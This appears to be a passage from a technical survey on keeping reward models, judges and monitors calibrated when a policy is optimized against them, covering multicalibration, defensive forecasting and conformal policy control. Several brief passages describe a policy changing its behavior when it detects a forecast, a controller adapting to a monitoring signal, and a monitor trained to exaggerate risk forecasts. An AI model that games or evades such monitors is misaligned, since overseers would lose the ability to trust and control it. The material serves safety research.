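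"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help in a constant share of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper also gives an algorithm for cases where the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that is learnable online and an action that was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent imitates what it has learned of the mentor's policy, and asks for help when the mentor has not taken the proposed action in any similar situation. As the number of rounds grows, both the share of rounds in which it asks and its average shortfall against the mentor approach zero.

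The similarity assumption is demanding when situations have many features. If each feature has to match to within a tenth of its range, ten features divide the possible situations into ten billion cells, and the agent may need help in each cell it visits.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, reached a similar conclusion for an idealized agent that plans ahead. The agent keeps a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. It sometimes defers to a mentor, with a probability that falls to zero over time, and it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. If its models satisfy a condition on how they represent the world, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is also very unlikely to cause any event of a kind that has never happened before. Nobody could run this agent on a realistic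 problem.

An agent that imitates an expert can also take the simpler option of stopping. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron from single inputs to whole sequences of actions, to decide when such an agent should stop because its environment no longer behaves as it did in training. Stopping and asking for help both depend on the situation staying safe in the meantime. For example, an agent that halts halfway through a database migration may do more damage than one that finishes it badly.

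### Choosing when to forecast an average

"Selective prediction" also refers to a problem in which a forecaster watches a sequence of zeros and ones and must predict, once, the average of a stretch of upcoming values, choosing both when to predict and how long the stretch is. Drucker (2013), in *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty*, and Qiao and Valiant (2019), in *A Theory of Selective Prediction*, study this problem. One method picks a random scale, such as 1,000 or 30,000 values, and predicts that the next stretch will have the same average as the last one. The averages of neighboring stretches cannot differ much at every scale, because their squared differences, averaged at each scale and summed over all doublings of length, come to at most 1. A sequence of a million values has about 20 doublings, so the expected squared error is at most about 1/20, or a typical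 error of 22 percentage points. Qiao and Valiant proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. An operator could use such a forecast to predict the share of harmful outputs in the coming days, but not to tell which outputs are harmful. The guarantee also requires a sequence that does not react to the forecast, so it doesn't cover a policy that changes its behavior once it detects that a forecast is under way.

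## Calibration when the policy selects among the forecasts

Many judges output a probability, for example that an answer is correct or that an agent's next step will cause damage. Such a judge is calibrated if, among the cases it gives probability $p$, the event happens in about a fraction $p$ of them. Online algorithms can keep forecasts calibrated without assuming that any candidate judge is right about every input. But calibration holds only on average over the outputs that share a forecast, and optimization can change which outputs those are.

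Suppose a judge forecasts a 0.8 probability of success for every output in a group. On the reference distribution, half of these outputs always succeed and the other half succeed 60% of the time, so the group succeeds 80% of the time and the judge is calibrated. If the policy later produces only outputs from the second half, the judge still forecasts 0.8, which is 0.2 too high. Within the group, this shift requires a density ratio of only 2 and a KL divergence of 0.69 nats.

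Training on the judge's scores does not directly favor any output over another with the same score. If the density ratio between the trained and original policies depends only on the score, every output with a given score becomes more or less likely by the same factor, so the success rate at that score stays the same. For a single prompt, the ratio depends only on the score under best-of-n sampling and at the exact optimum under a KL penalty. A judge that is perfectly calibrated at every score on that prompt therefore stays calibrated in both cases, so best-of-n cannot lower true reward with such a judge.

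A judge calibrated on average across many prompts can become overconfident when a policy is trained to raise its scores. Suppose one prompt in eleven is easy, and every reply to it scores 0.8 and succeeds. On the other ten prompts, 10% of replies score 0.8 and succeed 60% of the time, while the rest score 0 and fail. Easy and hard prompts then supply equal numbers of replies scoring 0.8, and 80% of those replies succeed, so the judge is calibrated. Once training has raised every score to 0.8, ten out of eleven replies with that score are to hard prompts. The judge still forecasts 80% success, but the true rate is about 64%.

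### Multicalibration

The usual repair is to demand accurate forecasts on many overlapping groups of outputs as well as overall. Let $x$ be an output together with its prompt, $y$ its outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and $p(x)$ the forecast. A judge is multicalibrated to within $\alpha$ for a class $C$ of weighting functions if

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[c(x)\,(y - p(x))\big]\right| \le \alpha \qquad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

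Some researchers call this condition multiaccuracy and reserve "multicalibration" for a stronger version that applies the condition separately at each forecast value. The judge in the first example does not meet the condition. If $c$ is 1 on the second half of the group and 0 elsewhere, the average within the group is $0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.8) = -0.1$.

A boosting algorithm can correct an existing judge. It fits a regression to the judge's errors to find a function $c$ whose average product with those errors violates the limit $\alpha$, adds a multiple of $c$ to the forecasts, and repeats. If that average is $v$ and the average of $c^2$ is at most 1, adding $v\,c(x)$ lowers the mean squared error by at least $v^2$. The mean squared error starts at no more than 1, so the algorithm makes at most $1/\alpha^2$ corrections. In the example, the corrections move the forecasts for the two halves toward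 1 and 0.6.

The guarantee carries over to new policies by the same reweighting that governs test error. For a policy $\pi$ with density ratio $w$, covariate shift gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,y - p(x)\,] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\,w(x)\,(y - p(x))\,].$$

If $w$ belongs to $C$, the right-hand side is at most $\alpha$ in absolute value. The average forecast on the policy's outputs is then within $\alpha$ of their true success rate, even though nobody has labeled them. Kim, Kern and colleagues named this property in *Universal adaptability* (2022). It holds simultaneously for every policy whose density ratio is in $C$.

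The older approach corrects the judge for one new distribution at a time. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) weights the labeled data by an estimated density ratio. *HappyMap* (2023) points out that this ratio can't be estimated without samples from the new distribution, and extends the target-independent method to other tasks, including uncertainty estimates.

Choosing $C$ is somewhat circular. Correcting the judge changes the policy that training will produce, so $C$ has to contain the density ratios of policies trained on the corrected judge. The stronger version of multicalibration avoids this circularity for best-of-n and the exact KL optimum if each prompt is its own group, because their density ratios depend only on the prompt and the score. Nobody can calibrate a judge on every possible prompt, though, so a developer would have to group prompts into categories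 and hope that replies with the same score are about equally good within each category.

Kim and colleagues tested multicalibration on two American household surveys. They trained a random forest on 20,050 adults from one survey to predict death within 15 years, then used it to estimate the death rate in the other. The true rates were 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second. The uncorrected forest's estimate for the second survey was off by 1.11 percentage points, and the multicalibrated forest's by 0.52. The error shrank in 11 of 12 demographic subgroups, but among people aged 75 and over it grew from 0.5 to 2.2 points.

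### Policies outside the class

If the density ratio is not in $C$, the guarantee weakens in proportion to its distance from the class. Forecast errors are never larger than 1, so for any $c$ in $C$,

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,y - p(x)\,]\right| \le \alpha + \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,|w(x) - c(x)|.$$

A second experiment by Kim and colleagues shows the effect of this extra term. They predicted voting from online surveys and exaggerated the difference between the surveyed population and the target population. Corrections fitted with linear regression kept the error low. Corrections fitted with decision trees kept it low only when the shift followed a decision tree, and left considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic formula.

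Rare outputs remain a problem even when the class $C$ singles them out. Suppose $C$ contains a function that is 1 on some style of output and 0 elsewhere, and the style makes up a share $s$ of the reference distribution. A policy that uses only this style has a density ratio of $1/s$ on it, so the error is only guaranteed to be at most $\alpha/s$. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) also notes this bound. If the style is a flaw with a share of 0.1% and the tolerance $\alpha$ is 0.1%, the bound is 100%, so a multicalibrated judge may be wrong about every output with that flaw.

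A tighter tolerance requires more labels, and so does allowing larger density ratios. Checking 1,000 candidate ratios to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 86,000 labeled outputs if no ratio exceeds 10, and about 860,000 if none exceeds 100. Ye and Li also found that dividing the data into many small groups can slightly worsen a judge's overall accuracy.

All of this assumes that each input keeps its label, which may not hold when a monitor sees only part of what an agent does. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) allows for changing labels by letting the weighting functions depend on the outcome as well as the input. If the class $C$ of weighting functions contains the necessary density ratios, no remapping of the forecasts of a judge that passes can improve it much on the new distribution. But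 such a judge may not exist, because if $C$ contains the outcome itself as a weighting function, only a judge that predicts every outcome perfectly can pass.

### Calibrating forecasts online

Multicalibration requires a developer to guess in advance which policies training might produce. Online calibration avoids the guess by adjusting forecasts as outcomes arrive. In each round, a forecaster announces a probability $p_t$ and an adversary picks an outcome $y_t$ without seeing it. Both then become public. The adversary could be a policy that can produce either good or bad outputs that look the same to the judge. After $T$ rounds, the standard calibration error is

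$$\sum_{p}\,\Big|\sum_{t:\,p_t = p} (y_t - p)\Big|,$$

where the outer sum runs over all the distinct forecasts. Dividing by $T$ gives the average error per round.

No deterministic forecaster can keep this average small. An adversary that knows the forecaster's method can work out the next forecast, then choose success if that forecast is below 0.5 and failure otherwise. All outcomes at a given forecast are then the same, and each is at least 0.5 away from it, so the average error is at least 0.5. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) traces this impossibility to the statistician David Oakes.

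Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated against any adversary. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and the probability of each possible forecast, as long as it doesn't know which one the forecaster will draw. According to *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), the forecaster only needs to randomize between two neighboring values on a grid, such as 0.79 and 0.80.

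*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that starts with an easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's probability of success in each round and rounds it to the nearest multiple of $1/m$. Over $T$ rounds, rounding adds at most $T/(2m)$ to the total error. Chance also adds error, because if the forecaster uses some value $k$ times, the number of successes typically differs from its expected value by up to $\sqrt{k}/2$. With about $m$ values used $T/m$ times each, these differences add up to $\sqrt{mT}/2$. For a million rounds and $m = 100$, rounding and chance each contribute about 5,000, so the average error is about 1%. In general, the total error is smallest when $m$ is about $T^{1/3}$, and it then grows as $T^{2/3}$.

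A real forecaster doesn't know the adversary's probabilities. But von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to each of the adversary's strategies, it also has a single randomized strategy that does equally well against all of them.

### How quickly calibration error can shrink

The $T^{2/3}$ rate was the best known for more than two decades, until *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) lowered the exponent by a tiny, unspecified amount. The paper also proved that an adversary can force an error of order $T^{0.544}$, even if it fixes all outcomes in advance. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.663. The table converts these rates to average errors over a million rounds,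 ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Measure of error | Rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard calibration, best upper bound | $T^{0.663}$ | 0.95% |
| Standard calibration, best lower bound | $T^{0.544}$ | 0.18% |
| Smooth calibration | $\sqrt{T}$ | 0.1% |
| Multicalibration | $T^{2/3}$ | 1% |

The difference between 0.95% and 1% doesn't matter in practice, since the constants could easily outweigh it. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm to beat $T^{2/3}$, but its running time grows as $T^{7/2}\log T$, which is more than $10^{21}$ steps for a million rounds.

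The error can be smaller still when the policy's success rate changes rarely. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the rate stays constant over each of $J$ stretches of time, a total error of order $\sqrt{JT}$, up to logarithms, is achievable. If a developer's updates give the policy ten successive success rates over a million rounds, the average error is about 0.3%. With 100 successive rates, it is back to 1%.

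*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the $T^{2/3}$ rate for multicalibration cannot be improved in general, using a sequence in which each input reveals its true probability of success. A forecaster can sometimes lower its ordinary calibration error by moving forecasts away from the true probability so that new errors cancel old ones. But the proof uses three separate groups, for forecasts well above the true probability, well below it and close to it, so errors in one group cannot cancel errors in another. If there are only a few groups and they depend on the input alone, a developer can run a separate forecaster for each combination of groups and get the same rate as for ordinary calibration.

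### The adversary behind the smooth calibration rate

Standard calibration error groups rounds by their exact forecast, so tiny changes to the forecasts can change it greatly. If half of all outcomes are successes, forecasting 0.5 every time gives an error of zero. Adding a different tiny amount to each forecast puts every round in its own group, and the average error jumps to about 0.5. Smooth calibration error avoids this by pooling nearby forecasts. It is the largest value of $\sum_t f(p_t)(y_t - p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the forecast and $y_t$ the outcome in round $t$, over all weighting functions $f$ that stay between −1 and 1 and satisfy $|f(p) - f(q)| \le |p - q|$ for all forecasts $p$ and $q$.

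*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proves that the best achievable smooth calibration error is of order $\sqrt{T}$. The previous lower bound was of order $T^{1/3}$. Some of the proof ideas came from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Fair coin flips do not force the higher rate, because a forecaster can cancel past errors by moving its forecasts slightly away from 0.5.

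Their adversary makes this shading expensive. It tracks the running total $S$ of outcomes minus forecasts and sets a threshold $r = \sqrt{T}/3$, about 333 for a million rounds. As long as $S$ stays between $-r$ and $r$, the next outcome is a success with probability

$$q = \frac12 + \frac{S}{4r}.$$

If $S$ reaches $r$, the adversary chooses success in every remaining round. No forecast exceeds 1, so $S$ cannot fall and the error stays at 333 or more. If $S$ reaches $-r$, the adversary does the same with failures.

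A forecaster can try to avoid this by pulling $S$ back toward zero. Suppose $S$ is 100, so that $q$ is 0.575. To lower $S$ by 0.01 per round on average, the forecaster must announce 0.585. When $S$ is −100, it must announce 0.415 although the true probability is 0.425. Its high forecasts are therefore too high and its low ones too low. Weighted by $f(p) = 1/2 - p$, both errors have the same sign, so they accumulate at $0.085 \times 0.01 = 0.00085$ per round. Against fair coin flips, the same correction would add only $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ per round.

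Whatever the forecaster does, its expected smooth error over $T$ rounds is at least $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt{T}$, or 58 over a million rounds. The adversary doesn't need to see the forecasts, because it can simulate the game in advance using the forecaster's average predictions. For an upper bound, Ji and Gu cite a deterministic forecaster whose forecasts differ from perfectly calibrated ones by at most $2\sqrt{T} + 1$ in total, or an average of about 0.2 percentage points per forecast over a million rounds. A deterministic method can succeed here because smooth calibration pools forecasts just above and just below any value.

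### Useless and outdated forecasts

A judge can be calibrated without distinguishing good outputs from bad ones. Wu and colleagues note that a constant forecast equal to the average outcome is calibrated. If 70% of a policy's outputs succeed, a judge that always outputs 0.7 has no calibration error, but best-of-n sampling with this judge picks at random, and training on its scores gives the policy no signal about which outputs succeed. Dagan and colleagues give a similar example, in which it rains every day for the first half of a period and never in the second half. Forecasting a 50% chance of rain throughout is perfectly calibrated, and so is forecasting 100% for the first half and 0% for the second.

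Long-run calibration also allows large errors that last a long time. Suppose the policy spends 500,000 rounds producing only the outputs from the opening example that always succeed, then another 500,000 producing only those that succeed 60% of the time. A judge that forecasts 0.8 throughout ends with a calibration error of about zero, but its forecasts are too low by 0.2 in the first half of the run and too high by 0.2 in the second. People who start relying on the judge during the first half will be overconfident in the second.

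Multicalibration with a group for each kind of output would prevent that cancellation, but it gives little protection when a kind of output is new. Over a million rounds, the bound allows a total error on the order of 10,000 in each group. A group that appears in 50,000 rounds can have an average error of about 20%, and a group that appears in fewer than 10,000 has no useful guarantee. The developer also has to define each group before the policy starts producing that kind of output.

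### Outcomes that respond to the forecast

The covariate shift assumption fails when people or systems act on a forecast before the outcome is settled, as when an operator blocks the steps that a monitor flags. It also fails when a model predicts whether an agent will finish a task and that forecast determines how much more computing time the agent gets. It can fail even for a reward model, if annotators see its score before they decide on a label.

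Let $q(p)$ be the probability of the event after a forecast of $p$. A forecast is self-consistent if $q(p) = p$. If $q$ is continuous, such a forecast always exists, because $q(0)$ is at least 0 and $q(1)$ is at most 1, so the curve must meet the line $q = p$. For example, suppose an agent's step would cause damage 90% of the time if it ran, and an operator blocks the step with probability $p$, the monitor's forecast of damage. Then $q(p) = 0.9(1-p)$, and the self-consistent forecast is about 0.47.

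If the operator instead blocks every step with a forecast above 0.5, no forecast is self-consistent. Steps with a forecast of 0.5 or less run and cause damage 90% of the time, while steps with a higher forecast are blocked and cause none. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that proves wrong because it leads to social distancing.

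### Defensive forecasting

Forecasts can be calibrated on average even when no single forecast is self-consistent. Defensive forecasting does this by choosing each forecast so that its past errors can't grow in a consistent direction, whatever the outcome. Let $K(p, p')$ be a continuous measure of similarity between forecasts, such as a bell curve with height 1 at $p = p'$. Before round $t$, the forecaster computes

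$$S_t(p) = \sum_{s<t} K(p, p_s)\,(y_s - p_s),$$

which is positive if past forecasts near $p$ were too low on balance and negative if they were too high. It then announces a $p_t$ at which $S_t(p_t) = 0$. If $S_t$ is positive everywhere it announces 1, and if $S_t$ is negative everywhere it announces 0. In every case, $S_t(p_t)(y_t - p_t) \le 0$ for both possible outcomes.

In the sum of $K(p_r, p_s)(y_r - p_r)(y_s - p_s)$ over all pairs of rounds, round $t$ adds $2S_t(p_t)(y_t - p_t) + (y_t - p_t)^2$, which is at most 1, so the sum is at most $T$ after $T$ rounds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\big|\sum_t f(p_t)(y_t - p_t)\big|$ is at most $\sqrt{T}$ for every weighting function $f$ of size 1, where $K$ determines how size is measured. Over a million rounds, the average weighted error is therefore at most 0.1%. If $K$ also compares features of the outputs, the forecasts are multicalibrated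 in the same sense.

The argument makes no assumption about how the adversary or the environment picks the outcome, so the outcome can depend on the announced forecast in any way. However, it requires every outcome to be observed. If a person checks only a random 1% of outcomes and the forecaster multiplies each checked error by 100, the expected average error is at most about 2%, provided that outcomes don't depend on which cases the person will check.

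Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed how to turn online algorithms of this kind into a single randomized predictor for new cases. Unlike most results on performative prediction, the theorem doesn't require small changes in the forecast to have small effects. It assumes that forecasts can change the outcomes but not the mix of inputs, so it covers an operator who blocks steps in response to a monitor's forecasts, but not a policy that learns to take different steps.

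Calibration can be a bad goal in these settings. With the operator who blocks any step whose forecast is above 0.5, defensive forecasts stay close to 0.5 and are just below it about 56% of the time. The operator lets those steps run, and damage follows half of all forecasts, which matches the average forecast. A monitor that always forecast 1 would be badly miscalibrated but would prevent all the damage, because the operator would block every step.

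Even if accuracy is the only goal, a calibrated forecast may be the worst choice. Suppose people's responses to a forecast $p$ make the outcome occur with probability $q(p) = p$. Every forecast is then calibrated, but a forecast of 0.5 has the highest expected squared error, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has none. Perdomo proved more generally that a predictor can be multicalibrated for all bounded weighting functions and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Such a predictor is stable, meaning that no rival in the comparison class would have done better on the outcomes the predictor caused. But a rival might have caused outcomes that were much easier to predict. Ordinary regret likewise compares rivals on the outcomes that occurred, while policy regret counts the outcomes each rival would have caused.

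### Forecasts that depend on the response

A monitor can often avoid the problem by making a separate forecast for each possible response. It might forecast a 90% chance of damage if the step runs and 0% if the operator blocks it. Boeken and colleagues prove that correct forecasts of this kind always exist if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. Under these conditions, the true probability of damage given each response does not depend on what the monitor forecasts.

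Training a monitor to give correct conditional forecasts is harder. Developers normally train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, which rewards honest probabilities as long as the forecast can't change the outcome. Suppose a step has a 50% chance of causing damage if it runs, and the operator blocks any step for which the monitor forecasts a chance above 60%. If the monitor forecasts 50%, the step runs and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it forecasts 90%, the operator blocks the step and no damage occurs. The monitor is then scored on its forecast for a blocked step, which is 0% and correct. Its squared error is zero, so training would favor the exaggerated forecast.

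Boeken and colleagues describe scoring methods that can remove this incentive under certain conditions, for example by including the operator's own gains and losses in the score. But if the operator blocks every step with a high forecast, nobody observes what those steps would have done. Correcting false alarms then requires letting some flagged steps run, ideally in a sandbox where they can't do real damage.

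## Prediction sets and risk limits when the forecasts guide the policy

Conformal prediction attaches a range to each of a judge's predictions, such as a true reward between 0.6 and 0.8, and guarantees how often these ranges contain the truth. The guarantee holds for any judge, however inaccurate, and makes no assumption about the shape of its errors. But it requires later outputs to come from the same source as the outputs the developer used to set the ranges. Training a policy on the judge's scores changes that source.

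### From held-out errors to a prediction set

Suppose a developer has 99 outputs that the judge did not see in training, and people have established the true reward of each. The developer sorts the judge's errors on them by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.1, as a margin. For a new output that the judge scores at 0.7, the prediction set runs from 0.6 to 0.8.

This set contains the true reward with probability at least 90% if the new output comes from the same source as the 99 held-out outputs. The new output's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it can't exceed the margin. With $n$ held-out outputs and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the margin is the held-out error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up.

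A prediction set's coverage is the probability that it contains the truth. The argument requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 outputs is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, stress that coverage is an average over the randomness in the data, so it can be below 90% for a particular input.

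### How a policy breaks exchangeability

Suppose 90% of the reference policy's outputs are in a plain style, on which the judge's errors are at most 0.1. The other 10% are in an ornate style, which the judge overrates by 0.2 to 0.6. A margin of 0.1 covers 90% of reference outputs, as guaranteed. Training then shifts the policy toward the overrated style until half of its outputs are ornate. Coverage drops to 50%, because a new output is now five times as likely as a held-out one to have an error above 0.1. If every output becomes ornate, coverage is zero.

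A milder change can still matter. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) studied a robot controller that had not been trained to evade a monitoring threshold. It set the threshold on a disagreement signal so that 10% of planning steps should exceed it. On standard runs 15.6% did, and 33.3% did when the controller adapted its behavior to the signal.

### Reweighting the held-out errors

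If the developer knows the density ratio $w$ between the new policy and the reference policy, a method that Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019 restores the guarantee under covariate shift. It weights each held-out error in proportion to the density ratio of its output and reserves a weight for the new output, whose error is unknown and might be arbitrarily large. The margin is the smallest value for which the held-out errors at or below it carry at least 90% of the total weight, including the new output's.

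In the example, the share of ornate outputs rises from 10% to 50%, so ornate outputs have a density ratio of 5 and plain ones have a ratio of 5/9. Suppose the new output is ornate.

| Outputs | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, plain | 90 | 0.56 | 50 |
| Held-out, ornate | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| New | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The plain errors supply 50 of the 90 points of weight needed, so the margin must also cover eight of the nine ornate errors. If the nine errors run from 0.20 to 0.60 in steps of 0.05, the margin grows from 0.1 to 0.55. This restores coverage to at least 90% but makes the judge's scores much less informative.

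At a 10% miss rate, if the new output has more than 10% of the total weight, the held-out errors have less than 90%, and the method returns an unlimited range, which amounts to abstaining. Density ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so the weights of $n$ held-out examples add up to about $n$. For a miss rate $\alpha$, the range is therefore finite only if the new output's ratio is at most about $\alpha n/(1-\alpha)$. At a 10% miss rate, a finite range for an output that has become 1,000 times more likely requires about 9,000 held-out examples.

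### When the policy depends on the same data

This repair treats the new policy as fixed in advance. In practice, the judge is trained on the labeled data and then guides the policy, so the new outputs depend on that data. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift.

The simplest remedy is to split the data, using one part to train the judge and the policy and the other to compute the held-out errors. The policy is then independent of those errors, so the ordinary weights are valid.

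When there is too little data to split, the method has to treat each labeled example in turn as if it were the new one. It works out which policy the developer would have obtained by training on all the other examples plus the new output, then computes the density ratio under that policy. Because the new output's label is unknown, it repeats this for every candidate label. That generally takes a huge number of training runs, though $n+1$ are enough for ridge regression, a simple linear method.

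Fannjiang and colleagues tested both versions on protein design. They sampled proteins with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted quality. This is the exact optimum under a KL penalty of weight $1/\lambda$ if the reference distribution is uniform. On fluorescent proteins, with 96 to 384 training examples, coverage stayed close to the 90% target and peaked at 92.4%. But with the strongest optimization and the fewest examples, many ranges contained every value in the dataset. On virus proteins, with millions of training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, coverage was also close to 90%. Unlimited ranges were rare up to $\lambda = 4$, but more than 17% of ranges were unlimited at $\lambda = 7$.

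Iterated training repeats this feedback, because each policy depends on the labels from all earlier rounds. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proved that suitable weights exist whenever the data have a joint probability density $f$. Given the values $z_1, \dots, z_{n+1}$ but not their order, the weight of value $z_i$ is the probability that it came last:

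$$\frac{\sum_{\text{orderings ending in } z_i} f(\text{ordering})}{\sum_{\text{all orderings}} f(\text{ordering})}.$$

Under exchangeability, every ordering has the same probability, so each weight is $1/(n+1)$ and the method reduces to the ordinary one. In general, the developer has to know $f$ and sum over every ordering, and 20 examples have 2.4 quintillion orderings. The paper derives practical algorithms for several rounds of feedback covariate shift, because there the developer knows how each policy chose its outputs and the rule that generates labels never changes.

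### Choosing a policy by its prediction sets

All of these methods give valid sets for the outputs of a given policy. Developers would also like to pick the policy whose sets look best. In 2022, Fannjiang and colleagues recommended that protein engineers do this by comparing the widths of the sets at different values of $\lambda$ and choosing an acceptable tradeoff.

That choice voids the guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a descriptive use of conformal methods, which measures the uncertainty of a fixed policy, from a prescriptive use, which selects the policy. Selection favors policies whose risk looks low by chance on the held-out data. Suppose 20 policies each cause harm in 10% of cases, and a developer estimates each one's risk from its own set of 100 labeled outputs. The lowest estimate will be only about 5% on average, though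 that policy's true rate is still 10%.

### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues make the selection itself part of the calibrated procedure. The developer starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose average loss is already below a chosen limit $\alpha$, and an optimized policy $\pi$ of unknown risk. The loss might be 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. A cap $\beta$ then defines a compromise between the two policies,

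$$\pi_\beta(y) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi(y),\; \beta\,\pi_0(y)\big).$$

At a very low cap this is the safe policy, and at a very high one it is the optimized policy.

To set the cap, the developer labels outputs of the safe policy with their true losses $\ell_i$. For each value of $\beta$, starting from the lowest, the method computes the density ratios $w_i$ of these outputs under $\pi_\beta$ and checks whether

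$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}} \le \alpha,$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible ratio and $B$ the largest possible loss. The second term in the numerator assumes the worst about the next output. The search stops at the first failure and keeps the last cap that passed. It must start from the safe end because risk need not rise steadily with the cap. An earlier method, conformal risk control, required that kind of steady relationship.

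The table applies this to a flaw that appears in 0.1% of the safe policy's outputs and 50% of the optimized policy's, with a limit of 5%. It assumes the labeled sample contains the expected number of flawed outputs, rounded down.

| Labeled outputs | Flawed ones among them | Highest cap $\beta$ | Flawed share under the capped policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 13 | 2.6% |
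| 10,000 | 10 | 24 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 26 | 4.9% |

The first row shows why the worst-case term is useful. The sample contains no example of the flaw, but the cap still keeps the flaw rare because it prevents anything from becoming much more likely on so little evidence.

At deployment, the developer can sample from the capped policy without computing its normalizing constant. The developer can draw an output from the safe policy and accept it with probability $\min(1, \pi(y)/(\beta\pi_0(y)))$, repeating until one is accepted. When the cap is high, drawing from the optimized policy and accepting with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0(y)/\pi(y))$ is quicker.

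The theorem bounds the expected loss by

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\cdot\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average relative change in the cap when one labeled example is swapped for another. If $\alpha$ is 5%, $B$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 2%, the bound is 6.9%. Rare flaws can make $\epsilon$ large. In the second row of the table, replacing the single flawed output with a sound one would double the cap.

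The theorem does not depend on the judge, so the limit holds even if a developer trains the policy against a badly flawed reward model. This is because the cap comes from true losses on the safe policy's outputs. The theorem does require that the safe policy meets the limit, that the developer can compute both policies' probabilities, and that the mix of prompts stays the same. It also assumes exact weights. Over several rounds, these take too much computation, so the practical algorithm treats all past policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples. The guarantee is an average over prompts and labeled samples, so some prompts may carry much more risk than others.

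The paper reports three main experiments. The first tests an extension of conformal risk control on medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and selects a filter instead of a policy. The filter removes claims with low confidence scores to limit the share of false claims among those it keeps. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, this share stayed at or below every target, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

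In the second experiment, a learner chose which records to label in three datasets while trying to avoid records that an artificial constraint ruled out. Conformal Policy Control kept violations at the 20% limit, and the learner's prediction error still fell, in some cases further than without the limit.

The third is closest to language-model training. The researchers repeatedly used DPO to fine-tune a 14-million-parameter model that proposed 32-token sequences for a synthetic problem modeled on molecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. The caps kept violations near the chosen limits, and limits above 60% slightly improved the best sequences found, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A system that may fail 60% of the time is useful for search, but this result is little evidence about how well the caps would work at limits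 of 1% or less.

### When people respond to the threshold

Conformal Policy Control handles changes that the developer makes to the policy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, handle a population that reacts to a decision threshold in ways the developer can't calculate. Their method starts from a threshold that is certainly safe, such as sending every loan application to a person, and relaxes it in steps. Each new threshold must satisfy

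$$\text{measured loss} + \text{sampling margin} + \kappa \cdot (\text{size of the step}) \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The loss is measured on data gathered under the previous threshold, and $\kappa$ accounts for the reaction to the new one. With a limit of 0.3, a measured loss of 0.10, a sampling margin of 0.04 and $\kappa = 1.4$, the threshold may move by at most 0.11.

If $\kappa$ is at least the true sensitivity of the losses to the threshold, then with high probability every threshold along the way is safe and the loss at the last one is close to the limit. In a simulation of credit scoring, applicants could lower their apparent risk by 0.3 if that got them accepted. The simulation used 2,000 samples per round and a 90% confidence level, and the measured sensitivity was at most 1.38. The final loss stayed within the limit of 0.3 when $\kappa$ was at least 1.38, and also for some smaller values.

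Nobody knows the sensitivity in advance, so Li and colleagues suggest estimating it from domain knowledge. This is hard for a policy in training. Under a weak KL penalty, a tiny change in scores can greatly change the policy's outputs. At $\kappa = 1{,}000$, the step in the example would shrink to 0.00016.

### Long-run coverage for any sequence

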